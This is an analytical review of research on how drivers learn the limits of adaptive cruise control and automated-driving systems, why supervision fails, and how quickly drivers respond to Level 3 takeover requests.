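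Drivers seem to do most of their learning early. In a 2015 on-road study, Beggiato and three colleagues explained adaptive cruise control to 15 people who had never used it, then had them drive the same route ten times over two months. According to Singer and Jenness, learning, trust and acceptance developed most in the first drives and levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours. Limits participants had heard about in training but never experienced tended to disappear from their mental models.

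*An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (Carney, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022) followed owners for longer, without teaching them anything. The researchers recruited people who had bought their first car with adaptive cruise control in the previous six weeks, and 37 completed the study. The owners took the same test six times over about six months. It had 20 true-or-false statements, for which they also rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and three traffic scenarios in which they described what the car would do.

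| Week | Correct on functions | Correct on limits | Confidence, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 57.5% | 70.6% |
| 4 | 90.2% | 64.5% | 79.4% |
| 8 | 87.5% | 65.6% | 80.2% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 64.3% | 82.5% |
| 24 | 87.8% | 65.9% | 84.1% |

The owners knew the system's functions from the start and learned nothing more about them. Their score on its limits rose by about eight points, nearly all of it in the first month. That gain is uncertain, because chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. The rise in their confidence was much clearer, and it continued after they had stopped learning. The levels of the two scores are not directly comparable, because the lowest possible confidence rating counts as 25%, but the owners evidently became more confident in their answers while the answers improved little.

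Averages hide big differences between owners. At the end of the study, Carney and colleagues sorted the 37 owners into four groups by knowledge and confidence. Eighteen knew a lot, and their scores had risen by 15 to 25 points on average since the first week. Twelve knew less but were very confident. They averaged 67% correct, about four points lower than when they started, although their confidence had risen by almost 19 points.

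The researchers formed the groups from the final scores, so owners who happened to do well on the last test would land in a strong group and appear to have improved. The groups therefore don't show that some drivers are learners and others are not. The result for the twelve confident owners, about a third of the sample, is harder to dismiss, because after half a year of driving they were more confident but no better informed.

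Carney and colleagues also compared the owners with people from an earlier experiment. A group that had received extensive training scored higher than the owners, and a group that had received almost no training scored lower. They suggest that a short but thorough introduction can teach drivers more than six months of ownership does. But they had formed the earlier groups partly by screening people for what they already knew, so training does not account for the whole difference.

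### Why experience teaches rare failures badly

A simple calculation shows why months of driving may teach so little about limits. Suppose that a system fails on average once every m miles, that each mile carries the same risk, and that a failure on one mile makes a failure on the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting through one mile without a failure is then 1 − 1/m. For d miles it is that number multiplied by itself d times, which for large m is very nearly:

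P(no failure) = exp(−d/m)

If a system fails once per 1,000 miles on average, a driver who covers 500 miles has about a 61% chance (exp(−0.5)) of seeing no failures. If it fails once per 10,000 miles, the chance is about 95% (exp(−0.05)).

| Miles driven with the system on | Chance of seeing no failure, at one per 1,000 miles | At one per 10,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 500 | 61% | 95% |
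| 3,000 | 5% | 74% |
| 10,000 | less than 0.01% | 37% |
| 30,000 | practically nil | 5% |

The first row gives the length of the drive in Singer and Jenness's experiment. At either rate, nearly everyone would have finished that drive without trouble.

If one system fails on average once every 1,000 miles and another once every 10,000, a driver who initially thinks they are equally likely to have either should favour the more reliable one by odds of only about 3 to 2 after 500 miles without a failure. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the driver needs to cover about three times the average distance between failures, or 30,000 miles with the more reliable system. As makers improve their systems, drivers therefore need longer to discover from experience that those systems can fail.

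Failures cluster in conditions such as roadworks, faded markings and low sun, so the average failure rate matches hardly any individual driver's experience. A commuter whose route includes a junction that confuses the car may learn about the problem within a week. Another commuter, whose route has no roadworks, could drive 50,000 miles without learning that the steering fails in them, and then encounter them on a holiday trip.

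The calculation also assumes that the driver notices every failure, but drivers may miss a failure that has no consequences. Careful drivers brake or steer before the system reaches its limit, so they never find out whether it could have handled the situation. A driver who does notice a failure learns about only one kind of situation, whereas Carney and colleagues' test covered 15 points about the limits of adaptive cruise control alone.

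### When an update changes the system

Learning from experience also requires the system to stay the same, but the systems in modern cars often change. Fortune (2020) reported that systems designed to improve over time could add to users' confusion. When Tesla changed its speed margin in Europe in November 2026, what owners had correctly learned about how far the car would exceed a speed limit became wrong.

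The consequences of an outdated belief depend on how the system has changed. If an update removes a limit, a driver who still expects it will be more careful than necessary or will leave a useful function off. If an update introduces a weakness or removes a capability, the driver may wait for the car to do something it no longer does. An update can also reduce failures overall but cause new ones in situations the car used to handle.

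In the calculation, d goes back to zero for whatever the update has changed. Ten thousand good miles with the old software are only indirect evidence about the new software, and the driver seldom knows which parts of the old experience still apply. It is uncertain how quickly drivers notice the changes and adjust. Neither Singer and Jenness nor Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth measured this, because the system in each study stayed the same between questionnaires.

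### Teaching drivers about limits

Drivers need to be told about limits they rarely encounter on the road. Carmakers mostly rely on the owner's manual for this, but earlier research that Novakazi cites found manuals too technical and abstract, and little used. Singer and Jenness compared a short printed guide, which is easier than a manual, with a video and an on-road demonstration. About 30 people received each kind of instruction.

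None of the three formats was best at everything. After the guide, 63% correctly answered that the system does not respond to vehicles behind, compared with 90% after the video and 83% after the demonstration. But 97% of those who read the guide or watched the video knew that the automated steering would start only on a limited-access highway, compared with 70% of those who had the demonstration. Everyone received some instruction, so these figures don't show how much any format improved understanding. The only later test came after the drive on the same day, when the guide group did no better on the question about vehicles behind (60%).

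The demonstration is the closest these studies come to a good explanation by a dealer. People found it more useful than the video for learning how to switch the system on. It also seems to have made them more relaxed. The demonstration group kept their feet away from the pedals for 79% of the drive, compared with 58% for the guide group and 49% for the video group. They were also the least likely to take the wheel within four seconds when the system unexpectedly handed back control. A dealer who shows a customer how well the car drives may therefore raise the customer's confidence more than their knowledge.

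There is some evidence for interactive tutorials, in which the driver has to answer questions or carry out steps. *Outcomes of the educational campaign and driver training* (Beckmann, Fesalbon and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that found better understanding after either a manual or an interactive tutorial. Metz and colleagues recommend tutorials or videos for teaching people to operate a Level 3 system, but did not test them. Neither source reports whether the knowledge lasted.

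Beckmann and colleagues evaluated practical training by studying 172 people who attended Hi-Drive courses at five sites in Germany, Spain, Slovenia and Belgium between September 2024 and March 2025. Motoring clubs ran four of the sites and generally combined a classroom session with track exercises and driving on public roads. Participants judged statements about four systems, including adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, before and after the course.

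Scores rose for all four systems, but the improvement was uneven across participants. The test statistic the researchers report implies that the average gain was only about a third of the standard deviation of the individual gains. If those gains followed a bell curve, more than a third of the participants would have scored lower after the course than before. Guessing on the questionnaire would explain some of those declines. Participants also found the systems easier to use afterwards, while their trust in them hardly changed, so the course at least avoided the jump in confidence that ordinary driving can produce.

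The study had no comparison group, and its results may not apply to ordinary buyers because 57% of the participants already used driver assistance every day. The researchers gave the second test immediately after the training and report no later one. All 14 instructors believed the course had improved understanding, but instructors are likely to think well of their own course. They also noticed that older drivers had trouble applying what they had learned to their own cars, which differed from the training cars.

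Practice has one advantage that no explanation can match, because a trainer can arrange for rare failures to happen. At one of the sites, seven people practised with adaptive cruise control in a simulator for about an hour and a half. After a video on the system's limits, they drove through situations in which the car ignored a stationary vehicle, lost track of the one ahead, or accelerated into a curve. An owner might need years to come across all three. Beckmann and colleagues included these seven people in their overall results, so the benefit of meeting the failures remains unmeasured. (Practising the takeover itself is a separate skill from knowing when the system will fail.)

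A clearer display would leave drivers with less to remember. The IIHS tested how well people understood an existing display by showing 80 volunteers videos filmed from the driver's seat of the 2017 E-Class. The car's steering wheel symbol is green while lane centring is active and grey when road conditions have made it inactive. Half the volunteers first received a brief explanation of the symbols.

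In the IIHS study, most participants who did not receive the explanation had difficulty telling when lane centring was inactive. Many who received it could tell, but often could not say why the steering had stopped. Most people in both groups struggled to understand what was happening when a vehicle ahead was still too far away for the car to detect. The IIHS suggests using more obvious symbols and adding sounds, though drivers often find sounds annoying. It tested only Mercedes's existing display, so it could not determine how much a better one would help. Novakazi cites a review that found conflicting results on how displays affect drivers when control passes between them and the car.

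Even a perfect display of this kind can only show that the steering has stopped, which is too late for the driver at the roadworks.

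## Whether better understanding makes better supervision

Courses, manuals and clearer displays can make driving safer only if understanding a system helps drivers supervise it better. Researchers have good evidence that better-informed drivers react sooner when a system reaches its limits. But they have also seen drivers look at an obstacle and drive into it despite careful instruction.

### Better-informed drivers react sooner

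Much of the case for teaching drivers about these systems rests on an experiment in a driving simulator at the University of Iowa. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies* (2020) describes how 78 experienced drivers used adaptive cruise control in a full Toyota Camry cab surrounded by a display. All of them learned how to switch the system on and adjust it, and half also received detailed information about what it does and where it fails. On a test before the drive, the half with the detailed information answered 93% of the questions correctly and the other half 66%. The less informed group was probably not unusually ignorant, since American owners of adaptive cruise control averaged about 65% on a different test in the survey by Mason and colleagues.

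The drivers then met several risky situations, usually with one or two vehicles in the next lane, which made a quick swerve difficult. The system did not react to a work zone, a slow motorcycle, or a vehicle ahead that was off to one side. When a slow vehicle appeared directly ahead, the system began to brake as it should.

| Situation | Did the system respond? | Which group switched it off more often? | Which group switched it off sooner? |
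|---|---|---|---|
| Work zone | No | No difference | Informed |
| Vehicle off to one side | No | No difference | Informed |
| Slow motorcycle | No | Informed | Informed |
| Slow vehicle directly ahead | Yes | Informed | No difference |

In the three situations without a response, the less informed drivers also came much closer to the obstacle before they switched the system off. They had more collisions too, but there were few collisions overall, so the timing is better evidence.

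In the last row, the informed drivers switched the system off more often even when it was working, so part of the effect may have been a general readiness to step in. But they reacted faster only where the system had failed to respond. This suggests that they could tell those situations apart from the one it could handle, since drivers who had only become more nervous would have reacted faster everywhere.

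The experiment does not isolate the effect of the lesson. The researchers assigned people to groups using a screening questionnaire, so the groups already differed before the lesson. Drivers with higher test scores also reacted faster, but those drivers may have had more experience or more interest in cars. The task was easier than supervising a Level 2 system, because adaptive cruise control leaves the steering to the driver. The drivers also met several hazards in one session, so they had good reason to expect the next one.

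### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

A series of Swedish experiments made the hazard much harder to expect. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues put drivers in a Volvo on a test track near Gothenburg. The car steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 km/h for half an hour, almost without fault. Then the car in front swerved to reveal either a full garbage bag or a stationary balloon made to look like a car. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning.

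All 76 drivers who faced this test had received instructions. Sixteen had read in a two-page manual that the car had limitations and that they had to supervise it as they would in normal driving. The other 60 had taken a half-hour class, usually between a day and two weeks earlier. They learned there that the car did not detect objects on the road, and they watched a video in which the driver had to brake or steer around one. Everyone also received attention reminders after looking away for too long.

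Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues later examined the video of these drivers frame by frame in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021). The obstacle first came into view about 11 seconds before the car reached it, disappeared behind the car in front, and reappeared with about three seconds left. All but one of the drivers had their eyes on the road for the last two seconds, yet about a third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel.

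Holding the wheel did not seem to help drivers steer in time either. Of the 60 drivers who had taken the class, nine of the 30 who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who were free to let go. The difference is small enough to be chance.

The drivers' expectations made a large difference. Of those who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. One recalled, "At first I thought, no it might handle this". Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the car to handle the situation, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 who reported low trust did.

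High-trust drivers noticed the obstacle about as early as low-trust drivers but steered later. In both groups, the typical driver first looked surprised about seven and a half seconds before reaching the obstacle. The typical low-trust driver began steering 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and the typical high-trust driver 1.1 seconds before. At 70 km/h, they were then about 37 metres and 21 metres away.

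Pipkorn and colleagues offer an explanation for the delay. As a car approaches an obstacle, the obstacle looks larger and larger to the driver. In normal driving, people brake or steer when it grows faster than it should. Drivers who expect the car to brake tolerate more growth, because the view just before the car brakes looks the same as the view when it is not going to brake. By the time they can be sure that the car is doing nothing, they may have too little time left to steer. The experiments did not test this explanation directly, but it fits an earlier study that Pipkorn and colleagues cite. When adaptive cruise control failed to brake for the car ahead and gave no warning, drivers in that study braked later than people using ordinary cruise control, which never brakes for other cars.

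The trust ratings may be unreliable because drivers gave them after the event. A person who has just hit a garbage bag without steering away may be unable to think of another explanation, and so say they trusted the car.

The number of crashes that the instructions prevented is unknown and may be large. Five of the 16 people who read the manual crashed (31%), as did 16 of the 60 who took the class (27%), but groups this small could hide a substantial benefit from the class. More importantly, nobody faced the same test without instructions. Victor and colleagues did give another 30 people only brief instructions and no reminders, but for them the car braked by itself two seconds before impact. Only one had steered by then. Many of the others might still have steered in time, since the typical driver in the class-trained groups also started steering less than two seconds before the obstacle.

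### Three different failures

A driver who fails to step in may not have understood the system, may have understood it but not applied that knowledge, or may not have been looking. These failures can lead to identical crashes, and identifying each requires different evidence.

| Failure | What happens | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing | The driver has a false belief, or none, about the limit or about which function is on | A wrong answer when asked before the drive |
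| Knowing but not expecting | The driver could state the limit, but at that moment predicts that the car will cope | A right answer beforehand, eyes on the hazard, and a late response or none |
| Knowing but not watching | The driver knows the limit and the duty to watch, but is looking elsewhere | A right answer beforehand and eyes off the road |

Most of the drivers who crashed on the Swedish track seem to have known that they might have to act, but not expected that they would. This is uncertain because the researchers established what they had told the drivers, but not what each driver still remembered at the wheel. One driver who had read the manual said after crashing that they had not known they needed to act. Others may not have realized that "objects on the road" included stationary cars. But a garbage bag is plainly an object on the road, and among the drivers who took the class,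 as many hit the garbage bag as hit the balloon car (eight of 30 in each case).

Poor attention also played a part, even though the drivers were looking ahead at the end. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, analysed the whole half-hour for 54 of the participants to see whether earlier behaviour could predict who would crash. Seventy percent of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead. Slow reactions to attention reminders and an unusually fixed stare at the centre of the road were also warning signs. A driver who trusts the car has less reason to watch it or prepare to act, so the two failures are likely to occur in the same people.

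Expert knowledge does not rule out failures of supervision. In *My Self-Driving Car Crash*, Krikorian (2026) describes crashing while using Tesla's Full Self-Driving with his hands on the wheel. According to Electrek, he had built self-driving cars at Uber and trained safety drivers to intervene. He blames complacency brought on by a nearly perfect system. This is a single case, described by the driver himself, but it would be hard to attribute the crash to a lack of instruction.

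### Being wrong about which function is on

Mode confusion, in which a driver mistakes one of a car's functions for another, can arise suddenly during a trip. It may lead to a crash even when the driver understands both functions perfectly.

In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) studied 16 drivers whose own cars had adaptive cruise control. Each drove a Volvo on public roads near Gothenburg for about 45 minutes. The car had a real Level 2 system and a simulated Level 3 mode, in which a person hidden in the back did the driving. The researchers explained both modes beforehand, including the driver's duties in each. The Level 3 mode was available only on certain stretches, in light traffic with clear lane markings, and the car offered it when conditions allowed.

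Each driver used one display on the way out and another on the way back, in random order. One display had confused people in an earlier study. The researchers had made the other more explicit about what the car could do and what the driver had to do.

| Type of error | Drivers who made it | Cases with the older display | Cases with the clearer display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing something wrong or unnecessary, such as trying to switch on Level 3 where it was unavailable | 5 | 19 | 18 |
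| Mode confusion | 8 | 10 | 15 |
| Failing to do something required | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The newer, clearer display did not reduce the total, which was 33 cases, compared with 31 for the older display. The researchers traced most of the 37 wrong or unnecessary actions to drivers' earlier experience and beliefs, such as habits from their own cars, a general confidence that the car could cope anywhere, or things they had read. Some had read about other automated cars and assumed that the prototype could do the same. Mode confusion nearly always arose because drivers did not understand how the two modes differed in purpose.

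Some of these errors would be dangerous in an ordinary car, such as letting go of the wheel at Level 2 because the car seems to be in charge. Others would only waste the driver's effort, such as keeping both hands on the wheel and watching the road at Level 3, as several drivers did. The two failures to act came from drivers who responded to a takeover request by adjusting their grip on the wheel. They thought the request was about their hands, but they needed to press two buttons.

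Novakazi and colleagues conclude that interface design alone cannot prevent misuse and that preconceptions are a major cause of it. The evidence about preconceptions is weaker than it looks, because five people made all 37 wrong or unnecessary actions. The researchers also had to assign each error a single cause, relying partly on what drivers said afterwards. They tested only two displays, and a third might have worked better. Volvo supported the study, and a carmaker has some interest in a finding that its displays are not to blame.

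These drivers had heard the correct explanation but still held false beliefs, so the explanation had failed to give them the knowledge. Their errors therefore don't show whether knowledge is enough, although they are sometimes taken as proof that it isn't.

Mode confusion can be hard to establish after a real crash, even when the driver speaks openly about it. On 14 July 2026, Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers football team, was driving his Tesla in Palo Alto at about 20 mph when his phone fell out of reach and he turned to look for it. According to TMZ's *Kyle Shanahan Says Tesla Was on Autopilot When He Crashed* (2026), his car crossed the double yellow line and hit an SUV. Newsday (2026) lists a concussion and broken ribs, nose and hand among his injuries.

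Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* reports that Shanahan wrongly assumed the system was engaged, which would be mode confusion. But in the press conference quoted in NBC Sports' *Kyle Shanahan says his Tesla was on autopilot before accident* (2026), he said he did not know whether Autopilot had malfunctioned or he had "knocked it off" as he turned around.

Shanahan could well have switched the system off without noticing. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, based on interviews with Tesla users, describes drivers who accidentally disengaged the system by putting too much force on the steering wheel. One found this hard to avoid when trying to get the car to detect their hands on the wheel. A driver twisting toward the back seat might easily pull the wheel in the same way. If Shanahan did this, he believed the car was steering when nobody was. If the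 system was on and failed, he was right that it was on but shouldn't have relied on it.

In either case, he was not watching. He had used Autopilot for nine years, and said he had "zero worries" at 20 mph with the system on. He also said he normally would not take his eyes fully off the road. So he probably knew before the crash that he was supposed to watch the road, and would have learned little from a lesson about it. He might have gained more from learning how easily a driver can switch off the automated steering by accident.

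Data from the car can show which function was on, but not what the driver believed. After a Tesla killed a woman in her home in Texas, the driver told police that he had been using the self-driving software. Condon (2026) reports that federal investigators found he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The pedal record is consistent with his being confused about the mode, pressing the wrong pedal, or giving a false account.

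### What teaching can change

Teaching helps most when drivers do not already understand the system. In the Iowa experiment, a modest amount of information was associated with much better test scores and faster reactions. Drivers can also learn from experiencing failures directly. AAA (2023), the American motoring organisation, announced a study by its foundation on how drivers' understanding changes as they encounter different numbers and types of situations beyond the limits of adaptive cruise control. ITS Digest's *Exposure to Edge-Cases Helps Drivers Use ADAS* reports that encountering these situations improved drivers' knowledge.

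Explaining a limit again is less promising for drivers who already know about it but do not expect to meet it. Half an hour of smooth driving apparently outweighed a class taken days before. Victor and colleagues suggest that trust gained while driving may override what a driver learned beforehand.

Letting drivers experience a failure might help more, but the Swedish results are not encouraging. For the 16 drivers who had read the manual, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before the garbage bag appeared. Six did nothing about the drift, and five later hit the bag. But the drift may have been a poor lesson. When drivers did nothing, the car returned to its lane by itself after 8 to 18 seconds, which could have persuaded them that it corrects its own mistakes. A fairer test of this kind of teaching would use a failure that ends badly unless the driver acts, which a simulator can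 provide safely.

Drivers who understand the system but do not watch the road need attention reminders rather than more facts about it. These reminders matter because distraction tends to grow over weeks of use. Teaching can still help a little by giving drivers a specific reason to watch. "Always watch the road" is easy to agree with and forget, but a driver who knows that a tug on the wheel may turn off the automated steering has a reason not to reach behind the seat.

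Some of the delay may come from supervising itself. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, compared how people responded to the same kinds of hazard when driving and when supervising. When supervising, drivers made their first useful manoeuvre later and had less time left before a collision. Most had acted in anticipation when driving themselves, but supervising made them more likely to wait and react. Even a well-informed supervisor may therefore be slower to respond to a hazard than the same person driving normally.

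Victor and colleagues go further, rejecting the idea that every driver can serve as a backup for highly reliable automation. They argue that makers should either build systems that do not depend on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge. Their results support the claim that some drivers fail, but 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the obstacle, and it is not clear that a different design would enable the rest to avoid it.

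### From the simulator to the road

The results from the Iowa simulator and the Swedish track seem to conflict on how much knowledge helps, but the drivers faced different tasks. Those in Iowa steered throughout and met a series of hazards, while those in Sweden hardly steered, and most had no sign of trouble for half an hour before the obstacle appeared. Knowledge may help a great deal while a driver is alert to the possibility of failure, and much less after the system has performed well for a long time. No single experiment has varied both drivers' knowledge and the length of trouble-free driving, so this is only a plausible explanation.

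Ordinary supervision is closer to the Swedish experiment. According to Carscoops, Guy Mangiamele of AMCI Testing, which evaluates car technology, told the New York Times that Tesla's system might go 500 or 1,000 miles before making a mistake. An owner has far longer than half an hour to stop expecting a failure, and may have had no instruction. The 28% crash rate could therefore understate the problem.

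There are also reasons to think it is too high. The participants were all Volvo employees on a closed track with no other traffic, and two test leaders rode with them. Some said afterwards that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. Two of the five who crashed after reading the manual had decided not to intervene, which few people would do with a real stationary car ahead. This weakness is worse in the simulator, where nothing a driver does can hurt anyone. ITS Digest notes that the foundation warned of this when it reported its study of failures with adaptive cruise control.

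These experiments are more useful for comparing groups than for predicting how often real drivers will crash. The simulator's lack of danger affected both informed and less informed drivers, so it does not easily explain why the informed drivers reacted sooner. The artificial setting of the Swedish test also does not explain why only the trusting drivers crashed, although some of them may have trusted the test's organisers more than the car.

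Evidence from public roads has the opposite strengths. The drivers in the Gothenburg study faced real traffic, but the researchers could not let the car fail dangerously, so the study recorded drivers' confusion but not its consequences. Shanahan and Krikorian were in real crashes, but nobody had tested either man's understanding beforehand. Accounts of crashes also leave out well-informed drivers who stepped in and prevented one.

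## How drivers respond to takeover requests, and how practice changes the response

At Level 3, the car signals when the driver must take over, which removes the hardest part of supervising. In the Swedish experiments, 28% of the drivers supervising a Level 2 system hit an obstacle, although nearly all of them were looking at the road. *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) repeated the balloon-car version of the test with a simulated Level 3 system, which issued a takeover request before the vehicle in front swerved aside. None of the 33 drivers who received a request hit the obstacle, even though they had been free to read or use a tablet for half an hour.

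With so few drivers, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 9%. The drivers had also practised the takeover several times that day, so they knew what the signal meant and which buttons to press. An owner who hasn't taken over in an emergency for months, or ever, may not do as well.

### The stages of a takeover

In the earlier example, the driver is reading a message on their phone when their Level 3 car nears the roadworks. A chime sounds and an alert lights up behind the wheel. The driver must notice the signal and recognise it as a takeover request, then look up and work out where the lane goes, how sharply it shifts and whether a lorry is alongside. They must decide whether to slow down, steer or do both. They also have to put down the phone and get their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals. After they slow down or steer, they have to stabilise the car by holding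 a steady line and speed through the cones.

The stages overlap, and drivers do not always follow this order. Pipkorn and two co-authors timed some of the stages from video. Half of their drivers received the request when the car was 9 seconds from the obstacle, and half when it was 18 seconds from it.

| What the driver did | Average time after a request at 9 s | Average time after a request at 18 s |
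|---|---|---|
| Looked at the display | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| Put a hand on the wheel | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |
| Looked at the road ahead | 3.4 s | 2.9 s |
| Switched the automation off | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Began watching the road without a break until the obstacle | 5.7 s | 9.3 s |

Most drivers looked at the display first after the request, and on average they had a hand on the wheel before they looked at the road. Six of the 33 drivers switched the automation off without having looked at the road ahead. Drivers who received the request earlier took longer to settle their eyes on the road, probably because they had time to look elsewhere first.

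Getting physically ready to drive can take longer than understanding the takeover request. One driver had both feet up on the seat and was using a phone and a notebook when the request came, so she had to put them away and move her legs before she could take over. In a simulator experiment described below, some drivers first had to take off their reading glasses.

Drivers take even longer to stabilise the car and return to watching the road normally. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite on-road research in which drivers needed at least 15 seconds before they watched the road ahead as much as they do in ordinary driving.

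Takeover time, the usual measure, covers only the stages up to the driver's first action. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) found that researchers define that action differently. Some count touching the wheel or pressing a button. Others count only deliberate steering or braking, typically turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake more than 10% of the way. Under the first definition, a driver who quickly grabs the wheel and then freezes has a short takeover time.

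### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, published between 2000 and 2018. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different conditions, and the mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds.

That figure does not correspond to any particular situation. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown. Differences between conditions are more informative, because many experiments compared two conditions while keeping everything else the same.

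| Comparison | Difference in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | 1.33 s slower |
| Longer time budget, compared with a shorter one | 1.35 s slower |
| Visual task without a handheld device, compared with no task | 0.29 s slower |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and without a task | 1.19 s slower* |
| Sound, compared with a visual signal alone | 1.41 s faster* |
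| Request the driver could anticipate, compared with one they could not | 0.54 s faster* |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |

*From five or fewer studies.

The driver's age made no consistent difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that takeover time depends largely on how urgent the driver thinks the situation is, and less on how fast the driver could move. Drivers with more time use some of it to check the mirrors or adjust the seat. A long average takeover time may therefore result from a situation that wasn't urgent, and be a poor measure of the drivers' abilities.

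The same reasoning applies to handheld devices. Using a statistical model that accounted for several conditions at once, Zhang and colleagues estimated an average takeover time of 2.15 seconds when an urgent request with sound came during a visual task on a fixed screen. With a handheld device, the estimate was 2.71 seconds. This difference of about half a second is much smaller than the 1.33 seconds in the table, perhaps because people drop a phone faster when they can see a reason to. At 130 km/h, a car still travels about 20 metres in that extra time.

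Recent experiments listed by Liang and colleagues, who reviewed 100 articles, found average times in the same range as older experiments, such as 2.1 to 2.6 seconds in a 2023 study and 2.1 to 3.5 seconds in a 2024 study. The reviewers saw little value in re-estimating effects that earlier meta-analyses had already measured. In *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, Ansar and Farooq (2024) measured an average of 2.63 seconds for drivers who expected a request.

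*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator experiment on the later stages of a takeover. The 38 drivers took over for a pedestrian stepping into the road and for a crashed vehicle blocking a lane, and on some drives they also had a conversation or did a memory task. The researchers timed each manoeuvre from the driver's first action until the hazard was cleared. The type of hazard affected driving more than the extra tasks did, with longer and more variable manoeuvres for the pedestrian than for the crashed vehicle.

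The drivers did both tasks by talking and listening, with their eyes and hands free, so these results don't show that distraction in general hardly matters. Zhang and colleagues had also found no clear effect of listening or thinking on takeover time, but they did find an effect of looking and holding. The simulator also recorded the car's movements only once a second, so Azimi and colleagues could have missed small differences.

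### How much time a car should allow

Under UN Regulation 157, when the system can foresee a limit, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue its takeover request early enough that the car could still stop before the limit if nobody responded. When the limit is unexpected, the system must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem, and it keeps driving in the meantime. It must intensify the warning within the first four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car starts its minimum risk manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the request began, except after a severe failure.

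The ten seconds are therefore the minimum time the car waits before it begins to bring itself to safety. The car may still detect an unexpected obstacle less than ten seconds before reaching it. In ten seconds a car covers 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h, and a row of cones beyond a bend may not be visible from that far away.

Researchers have mostly tested shorter time budgets, often seven seconds. Liang and colleagues tabulate 11 studies whose recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. But in eight of them, the researchers recommended the longest or only budget they had tested, or an even longer one. An experiment that compares only four and seven seconds can show that seven is better, but not that it is enough, because it tests nothing longer.

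A budget has to cover more than the takeover time, because a driver who takes control at the last moment has no time left to steer. Liang and colleagues call the remainder the takeover buffer:

Time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

They subtract the takeover times from the recommended budgets in their table and get an average buffer of 6.0 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. This average has the same weakness as the recommendations used to calculate it. An experiment they cite is a better basis for choosing a buffer. It compared buffers of three to six seconds, and four seconds was the shortest that kept collisions down to the rate the researchers had set in advance.

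Drivers who receive a request long before they can see any reason for it may take it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers improve as the time budget grows past what the driver needs, then worsen when it becomes needlessly long. They propose that the car should predict each driver's takeover time, partly from cameras and sensors in the cabin, and add a suitable buffer. This would help most when the car can detect hazards far ahead, because a car that first detects an obstacle seven seconds away cannot give the driver ten seconds to respond.

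### When a fast response is a bad one

A driver who presses the takeover buttons within a second scores well on takeover time, but may switch off a system that is still steering correctly before seeing where the lane goes. A slower driver who looks first leaves the automation in control for longer, which does no harm as long as the car is still within its limits.

The shortest takeover times also tend to come from the worst situations. In a 2013 simulator experiment, drivers took over in 2.1 seconds on average when they had five seconds to do so, and in 2.9 seconds when they had seven. The researchers still recommended at least seven seconds. Compared with people who had been driving all along, drivers taking over in that experiment swerved or braked two to three times as hard, steered late or left their lane. Zhang and colleagues warn that a short takeover time can be a sign of danger, because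 people respond fastest when they have to take evasive action.

Drivers can also respond promptly but steer badly. In *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour in Level 3 Automated Vehicles*, Large, Burnett and colleagues measured where 49 drivers placed the car in the first ten seconds after a takeover. On the first day, they drifted more than two metres to the left on average, enough to put the car partly in the next lane. Most had just put down a phone or a book.

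The same researchers tried to get drivers to look before taking over. Half of the drivers saw a display that first advised them to check for hazards and then to resume control. In an emergency takeover on the fourth day, about 36% of this group checked their side mirrors. In the other group, told only to take control, about 4% checked the left mirror and nobody checked the right. The advice did not clearly improve steering in the following seconds, but the road was straight and traffic was sparse, so the drivers had little use for what they saw in the mirrors. The advice might have mattered a good deal at the roadworks, where there was a lorry alongside.

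Taking over by reflex can be safe when the driver already knows the surrounding traffic. The driving assessors whom Bazilinskyy and colleagues studied said they took over immediately, almost without thinking, but they had been watching the mirrors and neighbouring lanes all along. A driver who reacts as quickly without having watched the traffic acts without knowing whether the manoeuvre is safe.

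### What practice teaches

Taking over once makes the next takeover about a second faster, according to Zhang and colleagues. This is one of the largest effects they found, but it combines several kinds of learning. The driver has learned what the signal sounds like and which control to use, has felt how the car behaves when the automation disengages, and now expects another request.

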